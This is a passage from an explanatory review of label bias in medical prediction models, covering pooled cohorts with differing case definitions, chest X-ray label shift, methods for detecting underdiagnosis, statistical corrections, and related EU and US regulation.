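Many cohorts lack the data to apply the full definition. Schiborn and colleagues could assess nine of the commission's twelve clinical components in NHANES but only four in EPIC-Potsdam, a German study. They also point out that research on British volunteers relied largely on hospital diagnosis codes, so people with clinical obesity who had never been admitted were counted as preclinical. *Operational Approach to the Lancet 2025 Obesity Framework in Mexican Adults* found clinical obesity in 19.6% of adults in Mexico's 2023 national survey, using the cardiovascular, metabolic and functional indicators available there. A model trained on the Mexican and American surveys together could wrongly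 learn that living in Mexico protects against clinical obesity.

Two labels can also have the same prevalence but apply to different people. Park and colleagues found obesity by BMI in 43.8% of adults and clinical obesity in 44.7%, yet only 25.8% had both. Among people in their twenties, obesity by BMI was more than twice as common as clinical obesity (37.9% versus 14.1%). Among those aged 80 or over, obesity by BMI was much less common (31.4% versus 83.7%). A developer who compared only overall prevalence might combine a young cohort labeled by one definition with an old cohort labeled by the other, and the resulting model would misjudge how risk changes with age.

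### How pooling creates a gap between groups

Suppose that a disease is equally common at two hospitals and in two groups of patients. Hospital A uses a broad rule and labels 12% of its patients as having the disease, while hospital B uses a strict rule and labels 6%. Each hospital applies its rule equally to everyone, so neither has a gap between the groups. But 90% of group 1 attends hospital A, and 90% of group 2 attends hospital B. The pooled rates are:

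Group 1: 0.9 × 12% + 0.1 × 6% = 11.4%

Group 2: 0.1 × 12% + 0.9 × 6% = 6.6%

The rules alone create the gap of 4.8 percentage points. It equals the 6-point difference between the hospitals' labeling rates multiplied by the difference in the groups' attendance at hospital A (0.9 − 0.1).

Pooling also compounds any bias within the hospitals. If both hospitals label people in group 2 only three-quarters as often as equally ill people in group 1, the pooled rate for group 2 falls to 4.95%. Group 1's rate is then 1.3 times group 2's within each hospital but 2.3 times group 2's in the pooled data. Different rules can also hide a real gap. If group 2 were sicker, hospital B's strict rule could make the two groups' pooled rates look the same.

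If a developer gave the model the hospital as a feature, the model would predict the same risk for both groups within a hospital, but an average of 12% at hospital A and 6% at hospital B. A health system that ranked everyone on one list would still favor hospital A's patients, and therefore group 1. Leaving the hospital out may not help much, because models can often infer it from coding habits or the appearance of an image.

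### Chest X-ray models and the labels they learn

Many public collections of chest X-rays use the same disease names, which makes pooling them tempting. Cohen and colleagues matched 18 findings across collections by reading their label descriptions. They then trained neural networks on four large collections, with more than 200,000 images in total, and tested the networks on images from elsewhere.

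A model can perform differently on new data because the images differ, because the disease is more or less common, or because people would label the same image differently. If x is the image and y the label, these are changes in P(x), P(y) and P(y | x), and the last is called concept shift. Researchers who had earlier tried to make medical image models work at new hospitals assumed that concept shift did not occur.

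Performance depended heavily on the finding. The models worked well across collections for an enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs and fluid around them. They did worst on "infiltration", an imprecise term for a hazy area, with rankings reversed between the NIH collection and PadChest, the Spanish one. For pneumonia, models trained on the other collections did well on one another's images but poorly on the NIH images, and the NIH model did poorly too. This suggests that the NIH pneumonia labels differ from those in the other collections, which fits their poor agreement with later relabeling.

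The researchers also compared the models' predictions. Pairs of models trained on the same data from different random starting points had kappas of 0.75 to 0.86, which is roughly the highest agreement to expect. Models trained on different collections agreed poorly on uncommon findings. Some pairs disagreed even though both models had high AUROCs, and others agreed even though both had low ones. The researchers had chosen the best cut-off for each model on each test set, so badly chosen cut-offs do not explain these results.

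In another experiment, Cohen and colleagues trained a single network with a separate output for each finding in each collection. They penalized differences between collections in the weights for the same finding. The weights for masses, nodules, lung lesions, fibrosis and thickening of the lung's lining still differed, because the network needed different rules to reproduce each collection's labels.

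More than half of the findings transferred well while the rest varied widely, and Cohen and colleagues argue that this would not have happened if only the images had changed. Their argument is not decisive, because a different X-ray machine could obscure a small nodule without obscuring an enlarged heart. The relabeling results are stronger evidence because the images were identical.

A model trained on all the collections outperformed almost all the others. But Cohen and colleagues also trained models without the collection being tested, and concluded that the advantage came from learning that collection's own images and labels. They therefore advise against fine-tuning a model on a hospital's own data, because the model may only learn the hospital's labeling habits. This advice goes too far if the hospital's labels are reliable, because fine-tuning can also correct for real differences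 in machines and patients. A more modest proposal is to name each prediction after its source, such as "NIH pneumonia", and show doctors the predictions of several models.

### When a model appears to fail at a new hospital

In external validation, researchers test a model on data from another hospital. A drop in performance could come from the new labels, although researchers usually interpret it as a failure of the model. Suppose 90 of every 1,000 patients at each of hospitals A and B are ill, and a perfect model flags exactly those 90. Hospital A's broad rule labels all 90 as ill, along with 30 healthy patients. Hospital B's strict rule labels only 60 of the 90 as ill.

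| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a positive label | 120 | 60 |
| Patients the model flags | 90 | 90 |
| Labeled patients whom the model flags | 75% | 100% |
| Flagged patients with a positive label | 100% | 67% |

A third of the model's correct alerts at hospital B would count as false alarms. A model that had instead learned hospital A's rule would predict an average risk of 12% and seem to overestimate risk at hospital B by a factor of two. Recalibrating it there would fit it to hospital B's rule, which misses a third of the ill patients.

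The Massachusetts sepsis study isolates the effect of the labels, because only the sepsis definition changed between its AUROCs. Most studies across several sites cannot separate that effect from other differences between the sites. The four health systems that tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model all used Sepsis-3, but their patients, their testing habits and the details of how they applied the definition could all have differed. In the 2024 chest X-ray study, models that were fair at one hospital were often unfair elsewhere, but the outside collections also had different patients and sources of labels, so the unfairness may not come entirely from the models.

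Good results at a new hospital can also mislead if its doctors overlook the same kinds of patients. A more informative test is to have one team of experts label a sample from each hospital by the same rule. If the model's performance recovers against the experts' labels, the original labels caused the drop.

### Putting cohorts on a common standard

Common data models are the most widely used remedy. One, from the Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership (OMOP), puts every hospital's records into tables with the same structure and translates local codes into a shared vocabulary, so researchers can run the same program at many sites. This standardizes how hospitals store a diagnosis but not how doctors make it. An acute heart attack code from 2014 and one from 2016 can map to the same entry, although the 2014 code may refer to a heart attack seven weeks earlier. All of Us uses the OMOP model,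 yet researchers using its data have estimated the prevalence of clinical obesity at 35.5%, 36.1% and, in a study that Mancini and colleagues describe, 39.1%.

Cohorts can also adopt a shared case definition, but it has to specify every measurement and threshold. The commission allowed doctors to diagnose excess fat from a direct measurement but gave no cut-off for it. Even when obesity is defined by BMI, its prevalence depends on such details. *Prevalence of Overweight, Obesity, and Severe Obesity Among Adults* (Fryar, Afful and Saif, 2026) reports 40.3% for 2021–2023. Hwang and Laiteerapong found 42.9% in the same survey, partly because they used a lower cut-off for Asian adults and left out underweight people. *The impact of the Lancet Commission definition of obesity on its prevalence*, a study of East Asian cohorts, defined obesity as a BMI of 25 or more.

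Researchers can settle these details by sharing the code that assigns the labels, but that doesn't help when a cohort never took the necessary measurements. They can restrict the definition to what every cohort recorded, but it then covers a narrower construct. If they combined NHANES with EPIC-Potsdam, at most four of the twelve clinical components would remain.

Relabeling a random sample at every site is more direct. Reviewers apply one rule to patients with and without the original label, which reveals how often each site misses cases or adds false ones. The work grows with the number of groups. Confirming 100 cases in each of four groups at five hospitals means finding 2,000 cases, which would take about 20,000 randomly sampled charts if 10% of patients have the disease. Even then, an observed detection rate of 80% in one group at one hospital would have a margin of error of about 8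 percentage points. Sampling likely cases more heavily reduces the work. Reviewers also disagree. In one of the relabeling projects that Cohen and colleagues examined, three readers did not reach a unanimous decision on airspace opacity in 10% of the images.

Psychologists who give the same questionnaire in different countries test for measurement invariance. A measure is invariant if people with the same true level Y* have the same chance of each recorded value Y at every site:

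P(Y | Y*, site) = P(Y | Y*)

Nobody observes Y* directly, so researchers infer it from several questions that should all reflect it. In the usual model, the answer to each question is:

answer = intercept + loading × Y* + random error

The loading is the amount by which the answer changes when Y* rises by one unit. Researchers check first whether the same questions belong together at every site, then whether the loadings are equal, and then whether the intercepts are. If the loadings are equal, they can compare relationships across sites, such as how depression changes with age. To compare averages, they also need equal intercepts. For example, cancer treatment causes fatigue, so patients at a cancer clinic may report more fatigue than equally depressed people elsewhere. The clinic's intercept for the fatigue question would then be higher, and its patients would look more depressed than they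 are.

These tests can detect a question that behaves differently from the others, but not an error that affects all of them. If every answer at one site shifts in proportion to its loading, the data look exactly as they would if Y* were higher there. The tests also require several indicators of the same construct, so they cannot check a single diagnosis code. They are poorly suited to clinical obesity too, because kidney damage and knee pain can each qualify a patient for the diagnosis even if they have no tendency to occur together.

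Statistical harmonization adjusts the recorded values. A simple method subtracts each site's average from its readings and divides the result by the site's standard deviation. ComBat, a more elaborate method from genetics, is now common in brain imaging. Suppose the average systolic blood pressure is 140 mmHg at hospital A and 130 at hospital B. The readings alone are not enough to tell whether hospital A's cuffs read 10 mmHg too high or its patients have higher blood pressure. Subtracting the averages removes the error if the cuffs are wrong, but erases a real difference if the patients differ.

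Some methods preserve differences associated with chosen variables, such as age or race, but they need enough patients of each kind at every site. In the two-hospital example, they would rely on the 10% of each group who attend the other hospital. If the groups never shared a hospital, no calculation could separate the effect of the rule from a difference in illness.

Adjusting for the hospital would remove the 4.8-point gap. This is appropriate if the hospitals' different rules created the gap, but if both hospitals used the same rule and hospital A's patients had the disease twice as often, the adjustment would hide a real difference between the groups. To find out which is true, researchers can measure the same people by both standards, for instance by sending the same blood samples to both laboratories or asking staff at both hospitals to label the same charts.

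## How to detect measurement bias when the recorded truth is itself biased

Developers usually look for bias by comparing a model's performance across patient groups, using the recorded label as the correct answer. If the label misses more illness in one group than in another, a model can pass all of these comparisons and still give equally ill patients different predictions.

### Why a biased model can pass

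In the earlier example, 10% of people in each of two groups are ill, and doctors detect 90% of cases in group A and 60% in group B, with no false positives. A model calibrated to each group's records passes a calibration check against those records. But if doctors miss cases at random, a score of 12% means a true risk of 13.3% in group A and 20% in group B. The cost algorithm nearly passed the same check, because its scores predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients.

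Equal error rates can be just as misleading. Suppose 100 people are ill in each group, but only 90 cases are recorded in group A and 60 in group B. A model flags 80% of the recorded cases in both groups (72 and 48). Unrecorded cases are often less typical, so suppose it flags only 30% of those (3 of 10 and 12 of 40). The model then catches 75% of ill people in group A and 60% in group B, although the rates calculated from the records are equal.

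AUROC hardly responds to missing diagnoses at all. Suppose the model ranks a random ill person above a random healthy one 85% of the time in both groups, and that doctors miss cases at random. In group B, 4.3% of the people without a diagnosis are ill, and the model ranks recorded cases above these people only half the time. The measured AUROC in group B is therefore:

0.957 × 0.85 + 0.043 × 0.5 = 0.835

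In group A the AUROC is 0.846. A 30-percentage-point difference in detection has changed the AUROC by 0.011, which most evaluators would dismiss as noise.

Ceccon and colleagues propose a measure of label bias that requires no outside data. It averages the difference in AUROC between groups and the difference in how often the model ranks a positive case from one group above a negative case from the other. Wrong labels in one group should make its positive and negative cases harder to separate. The measure can therefore warn of label bias, but it gives the same result when a disease is harder to predict in one group even with correct labels. It may also miss consistent errors, because a model can learn them. If doctors never diagnosed a disease in women under 50, for example, a model could learn that rule perfectly.

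The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* describes G-AUDIT, which researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the FDA developed to check datasets before anyone trains a model on them. It looks for attributes that a model could use as shortcuts. In one set of images, the highest risks were image height and width and the year of collection. A check like this can reveal that a label is associated with sex or with a particular clinic, but not whether the association comes from the illness itself or from how people recorded it.

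### Two populations with the same records

Consider two populations of 10,000 people, each with a recorded rate of 6% and no false positives.

| | 10% prevalence, 60% detected | 6% prevalence, all detected |
|---|---|---|
| People who are ill | 1,000 | 600 |
| People with a diagnosis | 600 | 600 |
| Ill people labeled healthy | 400 | 0 |

The two populations can have identical records, including every patient's age, symptoms and test results, so any statistic calculated only from those records will be the same in both. More detailed records do not solve the problem. For patients with features x:

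recorded rate(x) = detection rate(x) × true rate(x)

A better model estimates the left side more precisely but still cannot separate the two terms on the right.

Researchers can narrow the range of possible prevalence by making assumptions. If there are no false positives, at least 6% of people are ill. If doctors find at least half of all cases, at most 12% are ill. But if 2% of healthy people were falsely diagnosed, the true prevalence could be as low as 4.1%.

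The same problem arises when comparing groups. Recorded rates of 9% in group A and 6% in group B could come from equal prevalence and unequal detection, as in the example. They could also come from 90% detection in both groups and prevalences of 10% and 6.7%, in which case a model's scores should be lower for group B.

### What a proxy can reveal about the construct

Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, work out when a fairness check on a proxy is informative about the construct. They focus on a criterion called sufficiency, which a score meets if patients with the same score have the same average outcome regardless of group. A score that is calibrated in every group meets this criterion, but so does one that is wrong by the same amount in every group.

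Ideally, checking sufficiency on an unbiased proxy would show whether sufficiency holds for the construct. A proxy is biased if even the best possible model for predicting it from each patient's features and group violates sufficiency for the construct. If a hospital applied a single cut-off to that model's scores, one group would in effect have to be sicker than the other to meet it.

Mhasawade and colleagues use causal graphs, in which arrows run from causes to effects, to look for conditions that would make a proxy unbiased. In some graphs the construct causes the proxy, as a disease leads to a diagnosis. The condition is then:

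P(proxy | construct, group) = P(proxy | construct)

For a diagnosis, this means that every group has the same detection rate and the same specificity. It is the condition psychologists call measurement invariance, with groups of patients in place of hospitals. In other graphs the proxy causes the construct, as high blood pressure contributes to a later stroke, and the condition is reversed:

P(construct | proxy, group) = P(construct | proxy)

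Among people with the same blood pressure, for example, strokes would have to be equally common in each group. The table shows what we can conclude when a model passes or fails a sufficiency check on each kind of proxy.

| Proxy | Check on the proxy | Sufficiency for the construct |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased, caused by the construct | Fails | Fails |
| Unbiased, caused by the construct | Passes | Holds, under further assumptions |
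| Unbiased, a cause of the construct | Passes | Holds |
| Unbiased, a cause of the construct | Fails | Fails, under further assumptions |
| Biased, either kind | Passes | Fails, under further assumptions |
| Biased, either kind | Fails | Could hold or fail |

Passing a check on a biased proxy is therefore usually a sign of bias. In the example above, patients with a score of 12% could have equal recorded rates only because their true risks differed.

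The further assumptions rule out coincidences, such as two differences that cancel, and proxies too noisy to show a difference. Mhasawade and colleagues leave the details to future work, but they are simple for a yes/no diagnosis with the same detection rate s and specificity c in both groups. Label error then multiplies the gap between the groups' true rates at any given score by s + c − 1, so if s + c exceeds 1, the recorded gap is zero exactly when the true gap is zero. A small study may still miss a gap because label error shrinks it. In the paper's simulations, the violation was also smaller on the noisier of two unbiased proxies.

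A more serious limitation is that in these graphs, a patient's features affect a diagnosis only through the disease. In practice, patients who frequently visit a clinic have more chances to be diagnosed. If one group visits more often, its recorded disease rate at a given score can be higher even when the true rates are equal.

Mhasawade and colleagues then tested their account on synthetic data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released, which imitates the patients in the cost study and covers 48,784 patient-years. They trained a model to predict medical spending, which they treated as a biased proxy for health, and used the number of chronic conditions as an unbiased proxy.

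Without race as a feature, the model failed on both measures, because at the 55th percentile of its scores, White patients had higher costs and Black patients had more chronic conditions. A developer who trusted cost might have added race to close the cost gap. Adding race did equalize costs at that percentile, but it widened the gap in chronic conditions. The original model had overestimated Black patients' costs relative to White patients', which partly made up for the lower spending on Black patients' care, and adding race removed this accidental correction.

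The number of recorded chronic conditions is a doubtful choice of unbiased proxy because it depends on diagnosis codes. But if doctors record fewer of Black patients' conditions, the true gap is larger than the measured one and the result still holds. The method requires at least one unbiased proxy, and Mhasawade and colleagues say it is unclear whether or how anyone could identify a biased proxy without one.

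### A second measure of the same illness

The most direct way to look for a biased proxy is to compare another measure of the construct between groups, among patients with the same score. In the cost study, laboratory results were the second measure. The test assumes that the second measure's errors do not depend on group, which is uncertain for HbA1c.

Two imperfect sources can also give an estimate of how many cases both missed, by a method called capture–recapture. Suppose diagnosis codes identify 60 people with a disease, a laboratory database identifies 50, and 30 people appear in both. The codes found 30 of the 50 people in the laboratory database, or 60%. If they found the same share of everyone with the disease, the total is:

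60 × 50 / 30 = 100

This assumes that appearing in one source does not make a person more likely to appear in the other. Suppose that 40 of 100 ill people never see a doctor, and that among the other 60, the codes find 45, the laboratory finds 40 and both find 30. The estimated total is 45 × 40 / 30 = 60, so the codes appear to detect 75% of ill people when they actually detect 45%. If members of the worst-served group are missing from both sources, the method will make that group look better served than it is.

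### Severity at first diagnosis

If doctors overlook a disease in one group until it is advanced, that group's patients should be sicker at diagnosis. Researchers can compare cancer stage, the number of failing organs or blood sugar level at diagnosis between groups, often using data already in the record.

The comparison assumes that the disease is equally severe in both groups and that doctors miss mainly mild cases. Suppose that half of the ill people in group A have mild disease and half have severe disease, and that doctors detect 90% of each. Half of the diagnosed patients in group A then have severe disease. Three possibilities for group B, each with 100 ill people, show how the test can succeed or fail.

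| Group B | Mild cases detected | Severe cases detected | Detection rate | Severe share of diagnosed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors miss mainly mild cases | 15 of 50 | 45 of 50 | 60% | 75% |
| Doctors miss mild and severe cases equally | 30 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 60% | 50% |
| Detection is good but the disease is more severe | 27 of 30 | 63 of 70 | 90% | 70% |

The test detects the problem in the first row, misses an equally large one in the second and raises a false alarm in the third. More screening in group A can also cause a false alarm, because the additional mild cases it finds lower the group's average severity even if doctors recognize symptoms equally quickly in both groups.

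### Later outcomes

Researchers can also follow people whom the records label as healthy, as Mullainathan and Obermeyer did with untested heart patients. If a larger share of these people in group B later need dialysis or have a heart attack, doctors probably missed more disease in that group. This assumes that undiagnosed disease leads to the event equally often in each group, and that other causes of the event are equally common.

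Death is recorded more completely than any other outcome, but it is one of the least specific. In the running example, 1.1% of the people without a diagnosis in group A are ill, compared with 4.3% in group B. If 5% of healthy people die within five years and the untreated disease adds 10 percentage points to that risk, five-year mortality among people without a diagnosis will be 5.11% in group A and 5.43% in group B. A study would need nearly 80,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. A slightly higher rate of fatal accidents in group B could also produce it.

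A more specific event, such as dialysis, gives a clearer signal but depends more on access to care. Patients who cannot get dialysis will seem not to have needed it. Cause of death is also more specific, but it is itself a diagnosis.

### Expert labels for a stratified sample

Experts can relabel a sample of patients, as long as it includes people whose records show no disease. Missed cases are rare in that group, so it is efficient to divide it into strata by the model's score and review more of the high-scoring patients. Researchers then weight each stratum by its true size.

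Suppose group B contains 10,000 people, of whom 600 have a correct diagnosis. Of the other 9,400, the model gives 500 a high score. Experts review 200 of these 500 and find 80 ill, which implies 200 missed cases. They review 300 of the remaining 8,900 and find 7 ill, which implies about 208 more. The estimated detection rate is:

600 / (600 + 200 + 208) = 60%

A team that reviewed only the high-scoring patients would have estimated the detection rate at 75%. But half of the estimated missed cases are extrapolated from the 7 that the experts found among low-scoring patients. Allowing for sampling error alone, the true number of missed cases in that group could be from about 80 to 420, and the detection rate from roughly 50% to 70%.

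The experts also have to be equally accurate in every group. It helps to hide the original label, the model's score and, where possible, the patient's race from them. For conditions that may not show up in a chart, like early kidney disease, a sound reference standard requires inviting the sampled patients for a test, and those who decline may differ from those who come.

### Comparing regressions side by side

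When some people have both proxy and reference-standard measurements, researchers can fit the same regression to each measure and compare the coefficients for group. The comparison of BMI with DXA used this method. In a linear regression, the difference between the two coefficients is exactly the effect of group on the measurement error.

Logistic regression, the usual choice for yes/no labels, can give different coefficients for true and recorded labels even when the error is non-differential. For example, with 60% detection and 99% specificity in both groups, true risks of 10% and 20% become recorded risks of 6.9% and 12.8%, and the odds ratio falls from 2.25 to 1.98. A better test is to check whether, among people the reference standard identifies as ill, the chance of a recorded diagnosis depends on group, and then to do the same for false diagnoses among the healthy.

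Both versions assume that people with a reference measurement resemble those without one. If the measurements come from routine care, doctors chose who received them, and selective testing distorts the comparison again.

### What rules and standards ask

The European Commission's *Article 10*, which gives the current text of the EU AI Act's data requirements, requires developers of high-risk systems to manage how they label data and to formulate assumptions about what the data are "supposed to measure and represent". They must also examine the data for biases that could affect health or lead to illegal discrimination. A developer who trained a model on cost would have to address the assumption that cost represents health need. The article does not specify how to test such assumptions.

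These duties do not apply yet. They are due to apply to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. These products include most AI-enabled medical devices, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *Medtech Regulatory and Compliance*. Taylor Wessing, another law firm, notes that a pending revision of EU device law could still make the device rules the main framework.

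Comparing labels between ethnic groups requires sensitive personal data, and the AI Act originally gave only developers of high-risk systems a legal basis to process it for this purpose. Since July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) has extended that basis to organizations that use AI systems, such as hospitals, and to developers of other systems. This should make bias easier to detect, though the processing must be strictly necessary to detect or correct it.

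In the United States, a 2024 rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits federally funded health programs from discriminating through "patient care decision support tools", including those that predict risk or allocate resources. Programs must make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them. Because this requirement focuses on inputs, it is poorly suited to addressing label bias. The requirement would have covered the cost algorithm because it used age and sex, but a hospital that examined only those inputs could easily have overlooked the label.

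The rule is still in force, except for its provisions on gender identity, which a court struck down (Federal Register, 2026). It is unclear how vigorously the government will enforce the rest, as the American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage* pointed out before the May 2025 compliance date.

In July 2026, the US health department (HHS, 2026) also ended liability for "disparate impact" under its regulations for Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bans racial discrimination in federally funded programs. LeadingAge, an association of care providers for older people, explains that the regulations had covered practices with a discriminatory effect as well as those with a discriminatory purpose. Biased labels usually have such an effect without anyone intending it. Section 1557 refers to Title VI for its own ban on racial discrimination,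 so the change may weaken that ban too, although a Milbank Memorial Fund commentary argues that disparate impact is a core feature of Section 1557's design.

In a non-binding draft guidance on AI-enabled devices from January 2025, the FDA asks manufacturers to explain how they established the reference standard and how uncertain it is. The FDA also asks for performance in relevant subgroups but sets no general limit on differences between them, as it does in its draft for pulse oximeters. In October 2026, the agency listed guidance on AI among its priorities for the next fiscal year.

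In 2024, researchers, clinicians and patients from several countries published the voluntary STANDING Together recommendations. They recommend that people who compile health datasets document where the data came from, how they were labeled and what biases are known or likely. They also recommend that developers identify groups at risk of harm and report how well a model works for each. A developer could follow all of this advice without measuring the detection rate in any group, but would at least have to record who assigned the labels and how.

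## Methods that correct for biased proxies

Anyone who knows a label's error rates can correct a recorded rate with one line of algebra. Rearranging the formula for the recorded rate gives:

true rate = (recorded rate − (1 − c)) / (s + c − 1)

In the kidney example, group B has a recorded rate of 6.9%, a detection rate of 60% and a specificity of 99%. The formula gives 0.059 / 0.59 = 10%, the true prevalence. Wrongly assuming a detection rate of 90% gives 6.6%. The records fit both answers equally well, so the correction's accuracy depends on the outside information used. That information can come from several proxies for the same construct, medical research, assumptions about how symptoms relate to disease, or reference measurements in a small sample.

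### Several measures of hidden health

Boeschoten, van Kesteren and colleagues (2020), in *Fair inference on error-prone outcomes*, treat health as a hidden variable that no single label captures. They used the data that Obermeyer and colleagues released from the cost study. For each patient they took eight indicators of health in a given year: total cost, avoidable cost, the number of active chronic conditions, blood pressure, cholesterol, HbA1c, and blood tests for anemia and kidney function. Each indicator follows the equation that psychologists use for questionnaire answers, with health as the hidden quantity. A second equation predicts health itself:

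health = effects of the previous year's features + effect of race + random error

Fitting both equations together shows how strongly each indicator reflects health and how well the features predict health. To score patients, the researchers set race to the same value for everyone, so two people who differ only in race get the same score.

A comparison model handled race in the same way but predicted only a cost-based risk score. Among patients with the same score from that model, Black patients still had more chronic conditions than White patients, and the gap was only slightly smaller than with no adjustment. Predicting hidden health instead removed most of the gap.

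To measure the bias in cost itself, Boeschoten and colleagues let cost depend on race as well as on health:

log cost = intercept + loading × health + δ × race + random error

The estimate of δ was 0.198, which means that White patients cost 21.9% more than Black patients at the same level of health (e^0.198 = 1.219; 95% confidence interval 18.7% to 25.2%).

The method assumes that the indicators are independent of one another among equally healthy patients. This assumption cannot hold exactly, because avoidable cost is part of total cost. The hidden variable may therefore be biased toward whatever the two cost measures share.

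As with tests of measurement invariance, the data can reveal bias in one indicator only relative to the others. The researchers repeated the test for each indicator and found a strong racial difference in the number of chronic conditions too, but little in avoidable cost or kidney function. Each test treated the other seven indicators as unbiased, so the results partly contradict one another, and bias in the other indicators can distort the 21.9% estimate. If doctors both spend less on Black patients and diagnose fewer of their illnesses, the estimate of hidden health will include part of the error.

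*Measurement Modeling of Predictors and Outcomes in Algorithmic Fairness* (Kraus and Kern, 2024) tested the approach on the same data but left cost out of the definition of health. Among patients with the same score, it found no racial gap in chronic conditions, cholesterol or kidney function. Gaps remained in blood sugar, blood pressure and anemia, so parity on some health indicators does not guarantee parity on others.

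They also examined fitting a separate measurement model for each racial group to address differential error. This gives each group its own intercepts, so both groups end up with the same average and any real difference between them disappears. In simulations, predictions based on separately scaled costs became less well calibrated as the groups' costs moved apart. In the health data, the choice made little difference. The mean squared error for Black patients was 1.005 with a common scale and 1.008 with separate ones, compared with about 0.58 for White patients in both cases.

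### Knowing who goes undiagnosed

A developer with only one label can still correct it if researchers have measured its errors elsewhere. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard, 2024) does this for diabetes, using estimates by Fang and colleagues that 16% of insured Americans with diabetes and 29% of uninsured ones had no diagnosis.

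In the model, each person has a hidden severity that depends on her features. She has diabetes if her severity crosses one threshold, but a doctor diagnoses it only if her severity crosses a second, higher threshold, so nobody receives a false diagnosis. Mikhaeil and colleagues set the diagnostic threshold above the disease threshold by 0.21 for insured people and 0.38 for uninsured people on the log-odds scale, which reproduces the published shares at a prevalence of 14%.

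Under the model, people with a true risk of 14% would have recorded rates of about 11.8% with insurance and 9.9% without. Training on diagnoses while holding these thresholds fixed adds the missing risk back. The thresholds also imply that doctors miss a smaller share of cases among people at high risk. At a true risk of 40%, the implied detection rates are about 88% with insurance and 78% without, compared with 84% and 71% at a true risk of 14%.

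The researchers tested the model on NHANES, where blood tests show who has diabetes. Ordinary regression trained on diagnoses underestimated risk for both groups, especially the uninsured. The corrected model was well calibrated for both. Its log score, which rewards accurate probabilities, improved from −0.333 to −0.324 and matched that of a model trained on the blood tests. The share of people it classified correctly rose only from 85.8% to 86.2%, because the correction mostly raises predicted risks without changing how people rank.

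This was a favorable test, because Fang and colleagues had estimated the undiagnosed shares from the same survey. Developers elsewhere would have to rely on published estimates, which differ. In the raw NHANES counts from a later analysis, the undiagnosed shares were 27% in insured people and 40% in uninsured people. If the share in uninsured people is 40% instead of 29%, a recorded rate of 9.9% implies a true rate of 16.5% instead of 14%.

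Mikhaeil and colleagues tested what happens when such prior knowledge is wrong, using a simulation in which arrests are a proxy for crime. The simulated arrest data contain only the total difference in arrests between neighborhoods, which combines the effect of heavier policing with any real difference in crime. A wrong assumption about the difference in crime brought back the disparities that the method was supposed to remove. The researchers recommend rerunning a model with a range of plausible values wherever prior knowledge is weak.

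### When another feature makes predictions worse

Leaving out a feature can also reduce the damage from a biased label. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) proved that adding a feature worsens predictions of the true outcome if, with the other features held fixed, its relations to the true outcome and to the proxy have opposite signs. Mikhaeil and colleagues restate this result.

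Insurance could be such a feature. In this example the insured and uninsured groups are equally large and otherwise alike.

| | Insured | Uninsured |
|---|---|---|
| True risk | 10% | 11% |
| Detection rate | 85% | 70% |
| Recorded risk, and prediction with insurance as a feature | 8.5% | 7.7% |
| Prediction without insurance | 8.1% | 8.1% |

Uninsured people are slightly sicker but appear healthier in the recorded data. A model that uses insurance status learns this reversed difference, and its mean squared error is 6.6 squared percentage points, compared with 6.0 for a model without it. In a two-group case like this one, including the feature also increases error if the recorded gap has the right sign but is more than twice the true gap.

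Applying the rule still requires knowing the sign of a relation that the records do not show, though Mikhaeil and colleagues' method requires more. The benefit of the rule can also be small. They report that adding insurance worsened the diabetes model, but the log scores with and without it were identical to three decimal places, and both versions underestimated risk. Their corrected model needs insurance as an input to adjust for the difference in detection between insured and uninsured patients.

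### Relative prevalence from incomplete records

Some studies aim to learn which group has more of a condition, not to predict it for each patient. Shanmugam and Pierson (2021), in *Quantifying inequality in underreported medical conditions*, show that the ratio between two groups' true rates can be recovered even when neither rate can. They apply this mainly to intimate partner violence. Clinicians record only about a quarter of cases, by one estimate, and the share they record varies between racial groups.

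The method requires each patient's symptoms x, group g and recorded diagnosis. It assumes that there are no false diagnoses, that clinicians in each group are equally likely to record any true case, and that the same symptoms imply the same risk in every group. Then:

recorded rate(x, g) = detection rate(g) × true rate(x)

Here is a small example with two kinds of patient.

| | Group A | Group B |
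|---|---|---|
| Recorded rate, patients with suspicious injuries | 10% | 5% |
| Recorded rate, other patients | 2.5% | 1.25% |
| Share of patients with suspicious injuries | 10% | 30% |
| Recorded rate overall | 3.3% | 2.4% |

In both groups, patients with suspicious injuries have four times the recorded rate of other patients, so we assign them a relative risk of 4 and everyone else 1. The average relative risk is 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.3 in group A and 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.9 in group B. Violence is therefore 1.46 times as common in group B, although its recorded rate is lower there. The absolute rates remain unknown.

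Shanmugam and Pierson applied this to women admitted to hospital from a Boston emergency department, using 5,544 diagnosis codes as the symptoms. They estimated that intimate partner violence was about twice as common among patients recorded as legally unmarried as among others, and that it was more common among patients on Medicaid than among those on Medicare. Both results agree with earlier research. They also simulated diseases on real hospital records. Existing methods sometimes gave more than four times the true ratio, while theirs stayed close to it. However, the simulated diseases met the method's assumptions.

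The method's weakest assumption is that patients with the same symptoms have the same risk in both groups. In the example, patients in group B have half the recorded rate of similar patients in group A, and the method attributes all of this to missed cases. If similar patients in group B really had half the risk, the records would be identical, but violence would be only 0.73 times as common in group B as in group A. The researchers suggest comparing the model's fit with that of a more flexible model and examining calibration in each group. Neither check can detect a difference in risk if one group's risk is the same multiple of the other's for every set of symptoms.

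They argue that their estimate is still useful as a lower bound if the group in which the condition is more common also has a higher risk at the same symptoms. That is true, but they go too far in claiming that the method would still identify which group is worse affected. If patients in group A had twice the risk of similar patients in group B, violence would be 1.37 times as common in group A, but the method would estimate the ratio at 0.68, wrongly implying that group B is worse affected.

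### Estimating disease in people nobody tested

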